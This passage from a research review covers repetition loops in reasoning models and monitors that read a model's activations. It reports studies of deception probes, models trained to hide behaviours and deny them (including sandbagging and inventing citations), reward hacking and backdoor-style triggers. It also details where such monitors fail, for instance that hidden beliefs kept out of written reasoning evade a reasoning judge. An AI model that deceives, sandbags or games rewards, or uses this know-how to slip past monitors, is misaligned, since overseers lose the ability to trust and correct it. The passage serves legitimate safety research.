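Single responses improved on every model, but the vote got worse on three of the four. During training, the errors of different responses became steadily more correlated, and the vote peaked within the first quarter of the run. The two largest drops varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.1 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.2 for Llama. On average, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones when voting with 16 responses, but 2.6 points worse with 160.

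Filtering by confidence did little to improve these votes. Williams and colleagues removed responses with a low average log-probability, choosing the share to keep by cross-validation. This added about half a point for the untrained models and the groups of adapters, but only 0.01 points for the fully trained models. Right responses still had a higher median confidence than wrong ones in every case. The filter probably helped the fully trained models so little because their responses to a given question were so similar that there were few dissenting answers to promote.

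Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote directly encourages agreement among its answers. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 problems, treating the majority answer as correct. The share of responses that agreed with the majority rose much faster than in training with the true answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after that share reached its limit. Final accuracy was 22%, compared with 63% for training on the true answers to the same problems. A vote share close to 100% is therefore weak evidence of correctness in a model trained to match its own majority answer.

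Splitting the training among several adapters kept their errors more varied. In Williams and colleagues' tests, these groups of adapters beat the single fully trained adapter in all 16 combinations of model and group size, but beat the untrained model in only nine. The single adapter is still the better choice for a system that takes only one response, because it had the highest single-response accuracy on three of the four models.

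## Experiments on repetition loops

Confidence is a poor guide to repetition loops, because a model's token probabilities rise once it starts repeating itself. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that entropy dropped almost to zero when a loop began. A system that stops low-confidence responses would therefore tend to let a looping response run to the length limit. Researchers have looked for the causes of loops and tested several remedies, including raising the temperature and retraining the model.

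### What counts as a loop

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, define persistent looping as a state in which a model keeps writing identical content, makes no real progress and doesn't stop by itself within the length limit. Researchers who count loops automatically turn this idea into a numerical rule, and their rules differ:

- Pipis and colleagues, as described earlier, require 20 occurrences of the same 30-unit run of text. The response doesn't have to reach the length limit.
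- Duan and colleagues distinguish number loops, in which a repeated block of digits fills more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the same sentence or group of sentences recurs.
- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, require a response to use at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed. At most 20% of its tokens may be distinct, and it must compress to 12% of its size or less.

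The measured loop rate depends on the thresholds used to define a loop. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed their rule to 10 units repeated 10 times, the loop rate of QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long formula that the model reused. The rule for number loops could also count a correct answer as a loop. One of Duan and colleagues' sample problems asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer would end in 700 zeros.

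Most responses that hit a length limit contain loops. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave programming problems to a range of open reasoning models and limited each response to 16,384 tokens. The limit cut off 3,298 responses, and 2,848 of these (86%) were loops under the 30-unit rule. The researchers inspected the rest and found some weaker repetition.

### Why loops came back

After the early work on GPT-2 by Holtzman and colleagues, loops became less severe as models grew and instruction-training data improved. Pipis and colleagues cite earlier research that linked repetition in a model's output to repetition in its training text.

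Repetition loops became a problem again with reasoning models, which learn from long solutions that restate facts, check earlier steps and start again. Each of these moves can return the model to an earlier point in its reasoning. In the Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 families, Pipis and colleagues found that the instruction-trained models barely looped, while the reasoning models built on them looped heavily. Duan and colleagues saw the same contrast in statement loops, which affected 10% of Qwen3-8B's responses but only 2% of its base model's. Number loops affected roughly a fifth of responses from both models.

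### Loop rates by model and size

The table gives the percentage of responses that looped in two studies. Pipis and colleagues used AIME problems and greedy decoding. Duan and colleagues used LoopBench, a set of 700 problems they created to cover tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and puzzles with many linked statements. The R1-Distill models are small open models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

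| Model | AIME, greedy | LoopBench, temperature 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 | – | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 | 92 | 62 | 19 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | – | 76 | 56 | 15 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 | 67 | 50 | 14 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 | 70 | 41 | 21 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 | – | – | – |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 46 | 30 | 20 |
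| Qwen3-8B | – | 36 | 29 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 40 | 31 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-20B | – | 62 | 22 | 25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 | 53 | 41 | 48 |

The rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Duan and colleagues also tested the models on AIME 2025, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on only 17% of problems at temperature 0.1. However, they used a different rule for counting loops. They also applied a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, while Pipis and colleagues applied none.

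The researchers also disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they do within a model family, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link between size and looping. On LoopBench, larger R1-Distill-Qwen models looped less at every temperature, but Qwen3-32B looped slightly more than Qwen3-8B. Differences in training can outweigh size. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later distilled model, looped on 23% of LoopBench at temperature 0.1, compared with 70% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

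How often a model loops also depends on problem difficulty. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest AIME problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more often on problems they could solve. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

Commercial models looped less. With thinking modes on and default settings, the 2025 models that Duan and colleagues tested looped on 5% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 23% (MiMo-V2-Flash) of LoopBench, and almost never on AIME or graduate-level science questions. There is some evidence that larger models still have the wider problem of not finishing their responses. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, reached the 16,384-token limit on 19% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

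### Errors in learning

A student model that reproduced its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more than its teacher, QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. They propose two ways such errors lead to loops.

In the first case, the step that makes progress is hard to learn, and an easy step leads backwards. Suppose the teacher moves forward 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. There are five possible ways forward, and the student can't tell which one is right. Training then leads the student to split the 70% evenly, so each way forward gets 14%. Going back still has 30% and is now the most likely single step, so under greedy decoding the student would go back every time, whereas the teacher would always move forward.

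Pipis and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the usual type of network for language models, to write out walks through a diagram. Each walk ran from a starting point to a junction with five branches, one of which led to the goal. With greedy decoding, the model often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When the researchers shortened the branches, the model could learn which one was right, and the loops disappeared.

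The second mechanism needs only small errors. In another version of the task, the teacher chose evenly among the five branches and started again after each wrong one. The student should have given each branch 20%, but its probabilities were slightly uneven and tended to favour the same branches each time it returned. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Under greedy decoding, it took its most-visited branch about 12 times on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited branches removed the loops and raised accuracy to 100%.

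These experiments isolate causes well, but a diagram with five branches is much simpler than a mathematics problem. (Pipis and colleagues also had to retrain the small models after a reader found an error in how the software handled padding. They report that some details changed but the main conclusions didn't.)

The researchers also found some evidence for the first mechanism in a real model. On an AIME problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to sort a pair. The researchers took the text up to the start of the final loop and had this student model and its teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, used as a judge, found a useful new insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. This is only one problem, but the result is consistent with the student giving too little probability to steps that make progress.

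### Attention and circular reasoning

Learning errors can explain how a loop starts. To explain why loops are so hard to leave, several researchers have studied attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. Duan and colleagues found that attention was concentrated on the first few tokens and roughly the last 128. This usually works well, but once the recent text consists of repeats, the model draws mainly on those repeats to choose the next token, which makes further repetition more likely.

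Xu and colleagues add a mathematical reason for this stability. In the models they studied, a token's attention score depends on its content and its distance from the current position, but not on its absolute position in the text. If a passage repeats every 50 tokens, 50 tokens later both the contents and the distances are nearly the same, so the attention pattern is too. The argument applies only once the model is already repeating itself, so it doesn't explain why loops begin.

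A small amount of repetitive training data can produce this effect. Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the training data for their diagram task, at a rate of one in a thousand. The model behaved normally at first, but after it had returned to the start several times, its probability of returning again rose towards 100%. In a model trained without the looping walks, that probability stayed roughly constant.

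A model's reasoning can become circular before its wording repeats. Duan and colleagues represented each sentence in a looping response by its average activations in the model's final layer, then sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar activations. The response was already cycling through the same few groups before the text began to repeat word for word. The sentences made much the same points in different words, often beginning with "Wait" or "But" as the model generated objections to its last attempt and tried again. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, such words were most frequent just before verbatim repetition began. Number loops can start instead when a calculation produces a long run of zeros or a recurring decimal, which fills the recent text with a pattern that the model continues.

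Zhang and colleagues tested whether abnormal attention causes loops or only accompanies them by altering attention during generation to bring it closer to the pattern in normal responses. The average loop rate over five models fell from 37% to 27%. This suggests that abnormal attention helps sustain loops, but most of them continued anyway. The researchers had provoked these loops deliberately, and they had too few spontaneous loops to check whether the result carries over to those.

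### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, and it often works. On LoopBench, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 92% of responses at a temperature of 0.1 and in 19% at 1.0. Temperature may not explain the whole drop, because Duan and colleagues also let the model choose among the top 30 tokens at the higher setting, up from the top 5.

The effect depends on the kind of loop. For Phi-4-reasoning, the same change cut statement loops from 33% to 9% but nearly doubled number loops, from 20% to 39%, so the total hardly changed. Duan and colleagues also warn that a high temperature can make reasoning less accurate, so a developer may have to choose between fewer loops and more accurate reasoning.

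Pipis and colleagues measured how much of the problem remains at a higher temperature, using a version of the hard diagram task in which the teacher sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the student rarely got stuck for long, but its walks averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. It reached the goal within the length limit in 72% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the teacher. In the task with small, persistent errors, a higher temperature was enough. The student's walks were as long as the teacher's, at about 30 steps, and it found the goal about 99% of the time. A developer can't easily tell which kind of error a real model has, though responses much longer than the teacher's at high temperature would suggest the kind in the hard diagram task.

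### Early warning from hidden states

If circular reasoning comes before repeated words, a monitor could raise an alarm before the loop is visible. Duan and colleagues built one for statement loops. They first trained a linear probe to distinguish the model's activations during loops from those during normal reasoning, which it did with an accuracy above 99%. That is an easy task once the text is repeating. Predicting a loop is harder, and the monitor does it by adding up weak evidence over many sentences:

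1. After each sentence, it averages the final-layer activations over the sentence's tokens.
2. The probe turns this average into a score. A score above zero means that the activations resemble those in a loop.
3. The monitor subtracts the typical score for normal responses and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model. The threshold is 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total in a set of normal responses.

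Suppose normal sentences score −1 on average and the highest total in the normal responses was 3. With a multiplier of 1.2, the threshold is 3.6. If five sentences score −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, the total rises to 0.5, 2, 4, 6 and 8. It passes the threshold at the third sentence, and a monitor that requires three totals in a row above the threshold raises the alarm at the fifth. One odd sentence usually doesn't trigger the alarm, because the total falls again when the scores return to normal.

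Duan and colleagues tested the monitor on eight models, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal responses for each. It caught between 64% and 76% of the loops before the repetition started, on average 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) ahead. It raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement for several sentences in a row, it caught slightly more loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

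A false-alarm rate near 30% is a serious problem when loops are rare. If 5% of 1,000 responses will loop and the monitor catches 72% of them, it raises 36 correct alarms and about 285 false ones, so only about one in nine is correct. The rate is also surprising, because the threshold was higher than any total in the normal responses used to set it. The probe's readings on the normal responses in the test must have been different, which suggests that a developer would have to recalibrate the monitor for each use.

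The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Duan and colleagues insert a short instruction telling the model to conclude and answer. In one test, they did this only after the repetition was visible, meaning that a pattern of digits had occurred 20 times or a sentence three times. For number loops, 58% to 80% of responses then finished their reasoning within about 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. For statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, acting on the early warning raised the share that finished from 80% to 88%. A response that finishes may still be wrong, and a false alarm could cut short reasoning that would have succeeded.

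Agents can also loop by repeating actions. Huang and colleagues describe agents that keep re-examining the same action or planning step, and cite user reports of loops in AutoGPT and LangGraph, two frameworks for building agents. A check that only looks for repeated sentences could miss such a loop if the agent describes the same step differently each time.

### Removing repeats from the model's memory

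*LoopGuard* removes repeats from the data the model uses for attention once repetition has started. For each token, a language model computes a key, which determines how much attention later tokens give it, and a value, which holds the information they receive. The software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache takes up a lot of memory for long texts, so some systems keep only the entries for the tokens that receive the most attention. In a loop, those tokens are likely to be the repeats, and Xu and colleagues argue that such systems make loops worse.

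LoopGuard examines the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop, which are few distinct tokens, text that compresses very well, and a top token with a probability above 90% for several steps running. If at least two are present, and a further check confirms that the text has stopped producing anything new or that its end is repeating, LoopGuard rebuilds the cache:

1. It keeps the first 32 tokens, so that the model still has the start of its instructions.
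2. It keeps an evenly spaced sample of the older text.
3. It deletes the repeated blocks from the recent text and keeps a sample of what is left.
4. If the loop soon returns, it rebuilds the cache again with less of the recent text.

The repeated text remains in the response that the user sees, but the model no longer attends to it.

Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, using prompts they designed to cause loops. Their benchmark is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' set. The table gives the range of results across both models and two kinds of prompt, with greedy decoding.

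| Method | Responses that looped | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.5–100% | 2,379–2,498 |
| Keep the first and most recent tokens | 97.2–100% | 2,418–2,498 |
| Keep the tokens with the most attention | 99.8–100% | 2,486–2,496 |
| LoopGuard | 1.3–2.7% | 1,326–1,457 |

Much of LoopGuard's benefit comes from when it prunes the cache. A version that pruned throughout, without waiting for signs of a loop, still looped in 80% of responses. A version that relied only on the top token's probability looped in 35%. LoopGuard didn't harm performance on an ordinary task, answering questions that require combining facts from several documents, where it scored 53.6 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for the full cache.

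The reduction is very large, but the test is biased towards LoopGuard. The researchers counted loops using the same limits on distinct tokens and compressibility that trigger LoopGuard's interventions, and they didn't report the quality of the rescued responses. LoopGuard also had to intervene about five times per response, so the models kept falling back into repetition. Both models are very small, and Xu and colleagues found that smaller models loop more readily. They also acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss text that repeats the same idea in different words. Duan and colleagues found that statement loops begin this way, so LoopGuard would probably intervene later than their monitor.

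### Training on shorter reasoning

Training can address the model's habits directly. With SEER, Huang and colleagues have a model learn from its own shortest successful solutions:

1. The model writes three responses to each training problem.
2. The trainer discards responses that are wrong or contain a loop, and keeps the shortest of the rest.
3. The trainer then removes unusually long solutions from the whole set. The cut-off is the median length plus the median distance from that median. For solutions of 500, 600, 700, 900 and 3,000 tokens, the median is 700 and the median distance is 200, so only the 3,000-token solution goes.
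4. The model trains on what remains.

Huang and colleagues applied SEER to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four software tasks. The model's reasoning became 35% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose on all four tasks, for example from 64% to 75% on mathematics problems that it solved by writing programs. Most of the accuracy gain came from training on the model's own responses, which gave 74.6% on the same problems without selection for length, compared with 74.9% for SEER. The selection mainly affected length, which fell by 40% on this task with selection and 19% without it.

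SEER reduced loops by up to 97%, but its benefits were uneven. On APPS, a set of harder programming problems, it shortened reasoning by only 14%, to an average of about 9,450 tokens. The method needs correct solutions to learn from, and the original model solved only 31% of the APPS test problems. SEER may therefore help least on hard problems, where most models Pipis and colleagues tested looped more often.

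## Tests of monitors that read the model's internal state

Probes can separate a model's lies from its honest answers almost perfectly when the test lies resemble those in the training data. They do much worse on other kinds of lie, and even a probe with a high AUROC may miss half the bad cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. Activations may also add little to what a capable reader could work out from the text, though probes take far less compute to run than a second model.

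### Building a linear probe

Duan and colleagues' early warning for loops relies on a linear probe. Researchers build probes for other kinds of behaviour in much the same way:

1. They collect examples with and without the behaviour, such as lies and honest answers, and label each one.
2. They run the model on every example and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Each token has its own list of several thousand numbers.
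3. They fit a weight for each of those numbers, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for lies and low for honest answers.
4. Using examples they kept out of the fitting, they choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm.

The usual method for step 3 is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a lie as σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the logistic function. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception probes, also includes a version that needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive examples and uses the differences as weights. For example, with two activations, if the deceptive examples average (3, 1) and the honest ones (1, 2), the weights are 2 and −1. The point halfway between the averages has a score, w·h, of 2.5, which is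 a natural threshold. A new response with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4 and sets off the alarm, while one with (1, 1.5) scores 0.5 and doesn't.

A mistake in step 4 can make a probe look much better than it is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their deception probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

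Probes add little computation because the model already computes the activations they use. A probe on 8,000 activations needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a second model with eight billion parameters needs roughly eight billion.

### From token scores to a response score

A probe gives each token a score, and the monitor has to combine these into a single score for the response. The simplest method is to average them, but this can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose five consecutive tokens score 10 and all the others score 0. The average is 0.5 in a 100-token response and 0.05 in a 1,000-token one.

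Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a single stray token can then cause a false alarm. A compromise is to average over a short moving window and take the highest average. With a five-token window, the harmful passage still scores 10, while a stray token with a score of 10 contributes only 2. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also describes a running average that gives half its weight to the current token and half to the previous average. An attention probe instead learns a second set of weights that determine how much each token counts.

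The best way to combine a probe's scores across tokens depends on the behaviour being monitored. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for recognising requests where a bad answer could do serious harm, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Attention probes, plain averages and averages weighted towards high-scoring tokens did best, probably because the stakes of a request often depend on the whole conversation. Using only the last token's score consistently did badly.

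### Semantic entropy

Probes for wrong answers normally need an answer key to label the training examples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that doesn't need one, so it also works on questions to which nobody knows the answer. It requires only sampled text and no access to activations:

1. The model answers the same question several times.
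2. A language-inference program, which judges whether one sentence implies another, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning.
3. The monitor computes the entropy over the groups. High entropy means that the answers disagree.

Suppose a model gives ten answers about a painter's birthplace, all in different words. Six mean Lyon, three mean Paris and one means Marseille. The semantic entropy is

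−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

The table compares this with the entropy over exact wordings, which treats every new phrasing as a new answer.

| Ten answers, all worded differently | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| All mean Lyon | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six Lyon, three Paris, one Marseille | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that the model makes up arbitrarily, so they tend to vary between samples. If the painter was born in Lyon and the model answers "Paris" all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero and the monitor does not flag the error. Reinforcement learning may cause the monitor to miss more errors, since Williams and colleagues found that it made the errors in different responses more alike.

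*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence did, on short questions and in longer texts. Withholding the answers with high entropy also raised accuracy on the rest. The review recommends the method as a safety check because it works with different models and needs no retraining. The main drawback is the extra computation. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer, and comparing every pair takes another 45 checks.

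A probe can avoid most of that computation by estimating semantic entropy from a single pass, without generating extra answers. To train it, the developer samples ten answers to each training question, labels the question as high or low entropy, and trains the probe to predict the label from the model's activations. The probe still can't flag errors that the model repeats consistently, because it was trained to classify consistent answers as low entropy.

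Probes trained directly on correctness can in principle catch consistent errors, but the evidence for them is mixed. Damani and colleagues' final-layer probe did little better than guessing. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which probes could still predict whether a model would answer correctly when the model had read only a description of the nouns and entities in the question. Such probes may be detecting topics that are difficult for the model, which is useful for deciding when to withhold an answer but gives little evidence of whether a particular answer is correct.

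### Probes for deceptive statements

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on about 200 simple statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probes learned to identify from the model's activations which instruction came before the statement. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes couldn't just rely on whether the statement was true.

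They tested the probes on ten datasets of responses by Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. Besides the standard instructions, they tried instructions that described particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives the AUROC on five of the datasets and the average over all ten.

| Kind of deception | Standard probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
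| Lies the model was plainly told to tell | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually scored the honest answer higher than the deceptive one. The last column is optimistic, since the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen beforehand on a small separate sample averaged 0.721. In tests on synthetic data, probes matched to a known type of deception often beat the standard probe, which suggests that some of the gain is real.

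Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Each dataset therefore has some difference between lies and honest answers that a probe can easily detect, but the difference in one dataset doesn't carry over well to another. The choice of instructions mattered far more than the choice of layer, and explained about 71% of the variation in performance both among 2,000 probes on Gemma and in a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

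A probe can also learn the format of its training examples. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography and found that it also separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception probes wrongly flagged fiction and role-play, which are untrue but not deceptive.

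Training probes on more varied text helps them handle changes of style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, describes probes that had an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests but did badly when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, the probes averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen, for models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. However, a new style is an easier test than a new kind of lie.

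More flexible detectors still do worse on new kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether a response was a lie, which changes the model's computations instead of only reading them. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Training on more kinds of lie didn't improve the results on new ones.

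The labels in that experiment were also uncertain. About a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information. Some apparent lies may have been random changes of answer, or explanations by a model that had no access to the real cause of its choice.

Asking a model whether a statement is a lie is a strong alternative to reading its internal state. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B detected lies this way with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, without extra training. In a separate comparison, Anthropic found that models classified their own statements with an average AUROC of 0.82, even though the test included lies the models had been trained to tell. Truth probes did worse than this prompting.

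### Models trained to lie

Most deception tests instruct or pressure the model to lie. A more worrying case is a model that has learned in training to hide something. To test a detector on such a model, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, since it may have learned only to repeat a false sentence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

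They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Each model had a hidden behaviour that it discussed openly in its reasoning but denied in its answer. One had learned to treat every user as a woman. It used feminine word endings when it translated a user's sentence into French, but said it knew nothing about the user's gender when asked. Others invented academic citations on AI safety or deliberately did badly at mathematics in English.

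The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. A detector that catches 40% of lies and clears 90% of honest answers scores 0.65, and guessing scores 0.5. When the original Qwen models lied on instruction, the detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. The scores fell sharply on the 13 models trained to lie:

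- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' kind of probe scored 0.52.
- A classifier based on the probabilities of yes-or-no answers to unrelated follow-up questions scored 0.50.
- A new probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on conversations that ended with a question about whether the model had lied, scored 0.65.
- A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82.

The last result overstates how well the method works in general, because the researchers had built these models to show their hidden beliefs in their reasoning and checked that they did. A model that kept its beliefs out of its written reasoning would be harder for such a judge to catch.

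Across 31 open models with between two billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. But no detector was accurate enough on the models trained to lie to support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% probability". Cooney and colleagues think detectors may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit, where investigators can use a moderate signal to decide where to look.

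### Probes for high-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes performed much better on unfamiliar data than the deception probes. The researchers used GPT-4o to write training examples in a range of tones, lengths and languages, and removed those that a simple word count could classify. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations, calls to software tools and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Each test set contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes requests.

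The mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as for monitors that use a separate language model with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the probes used roughly a millionth of the computation. But with the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes requests, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 requests were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43, miss 57 and raise 99 false alarms.

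These rates are too poor for blocking requests automatically but good enough for a first filter. In one arrangement, the probe scored every request and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B checked only the 40% on which the probe was least certain. This worked as well as running the larger monitor on every request. Combining the two also beat either alone at most levels of compute, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

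Adding just 32 labelled examples from the test setting improved the probes significantly, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language-model monitor. The researchers didn't give the language-model monitors the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probes.

Some of the probe's errors came from individual words. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". It missed requests that described money laundering as responsible, and scored a harmful request lower when it followed a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe's test results partly measure agreement with GPT-4o. People who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them.

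Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, retested monitors for high-stakes requests and found that those with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates. A monitor that used only the words of the request had an AUROC of 0.940, a probe 0.945, and a combination of the two 0.957. At thresholds set to keep false alarms below 5%, they caught 38%, 50% and 64% of high-stakes requests, respectively.

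### Reward hacking during generation

Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by filling an essay with keywords that a grader looks for. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal reward hacking while it is writing. They took three models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, and trained one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking.

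Their monitor has more steps than a plain linear probe:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, re-expresses each token's activations as a set of features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. A standard statistical method compresses these features, and logistic regression turns them into a probability of reward hacking for the token.
3. The monitor averages the probabilities over all tokens and over the last four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

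The researchers then tested the monitor on versions of the models that it hadn't been trained on, whose training data was 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. They used GPT-4o to label which responses were hacks. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, was between 0.76 and 0.95.

F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were. If 90% of responses are hacks, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.95. The paper gives neither an AUROC nor a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. All the hacking examples come from one benchmark. The monitor also learned to distinguish two versions of a model rather than individual honest and hacking responses, so it may partly recognise traces of the training data.

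Early detection looks possible but depends on the model. The monitor's scores for Llama were highest near the start of its reasoning and then fell, while its scores for Qwen rose towards the end. A system that checked only the first part of the reasoning would suit Llama better. The F1 scores above don't measure early detection, because they come from a test where the models gave no written reasoning and the monitor averaged over the whole answer.

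Letting the models reason at length raised the scores of Llama and Falcon versions trained with 5% or 10% hacking data, but not those of versions trained only on ordinary instructions. Wilhelm and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Longer reasoning may give a partly corrupted model more chances to pursue the score, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

### Modelling only normal activations

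Deception probes work best on the kinds of lie in their training data, and nobody can collect examples of every possible failure. Anomaly detection avoids the need for such examples. The developer records activations only during normal behaviour, computes the average and the usual spread of each, and flags any response that lies unusually far from the average. If the activations vary independently, the distance is

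√( Σ ((h − mean)/standard deviation)² )

Suppose two activations both average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response with activations (2, 0) is at a distance of 2, which is fairly ordinary. A response with activations (0, 1) is closer to the average in absolute terms, but its distance is 10 because the second activation hardly ever moves that far. In practice, activations are correlated, and the full formula adjusts for this. The developer can set the threshold at the distance that 1% of normal responses exceed.

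A natural test case is a model trained to behave well until a particular cue appears, such as a code word or a date. An anomaly detector can catch the bad behaviour without examples of it if the cue moves the activations far enough from their normal range, but it could fail if the cue changes them only slightly. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which used output probabilities instead of activations, had the same difficulty.

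Unusual activations can be harmless. An anomaly detector could flag a request in a rare language or about an obscure hobby, and in a busy service such requests may far outnumber dangerous ones. Harmful behaviour can also be normal for the model. Cooney and colleagues' model invents citations whenever someone asks about AI safety. If the developer's reference sample of normal behaviour includes such conversations, the detector will learn to treat invented citations as ordinary. An anomaly detector is therefore most useful when the developer has good reason to trust the reference sample and someone can examine the flagged cases.

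### Do monitors need the model's own computations?

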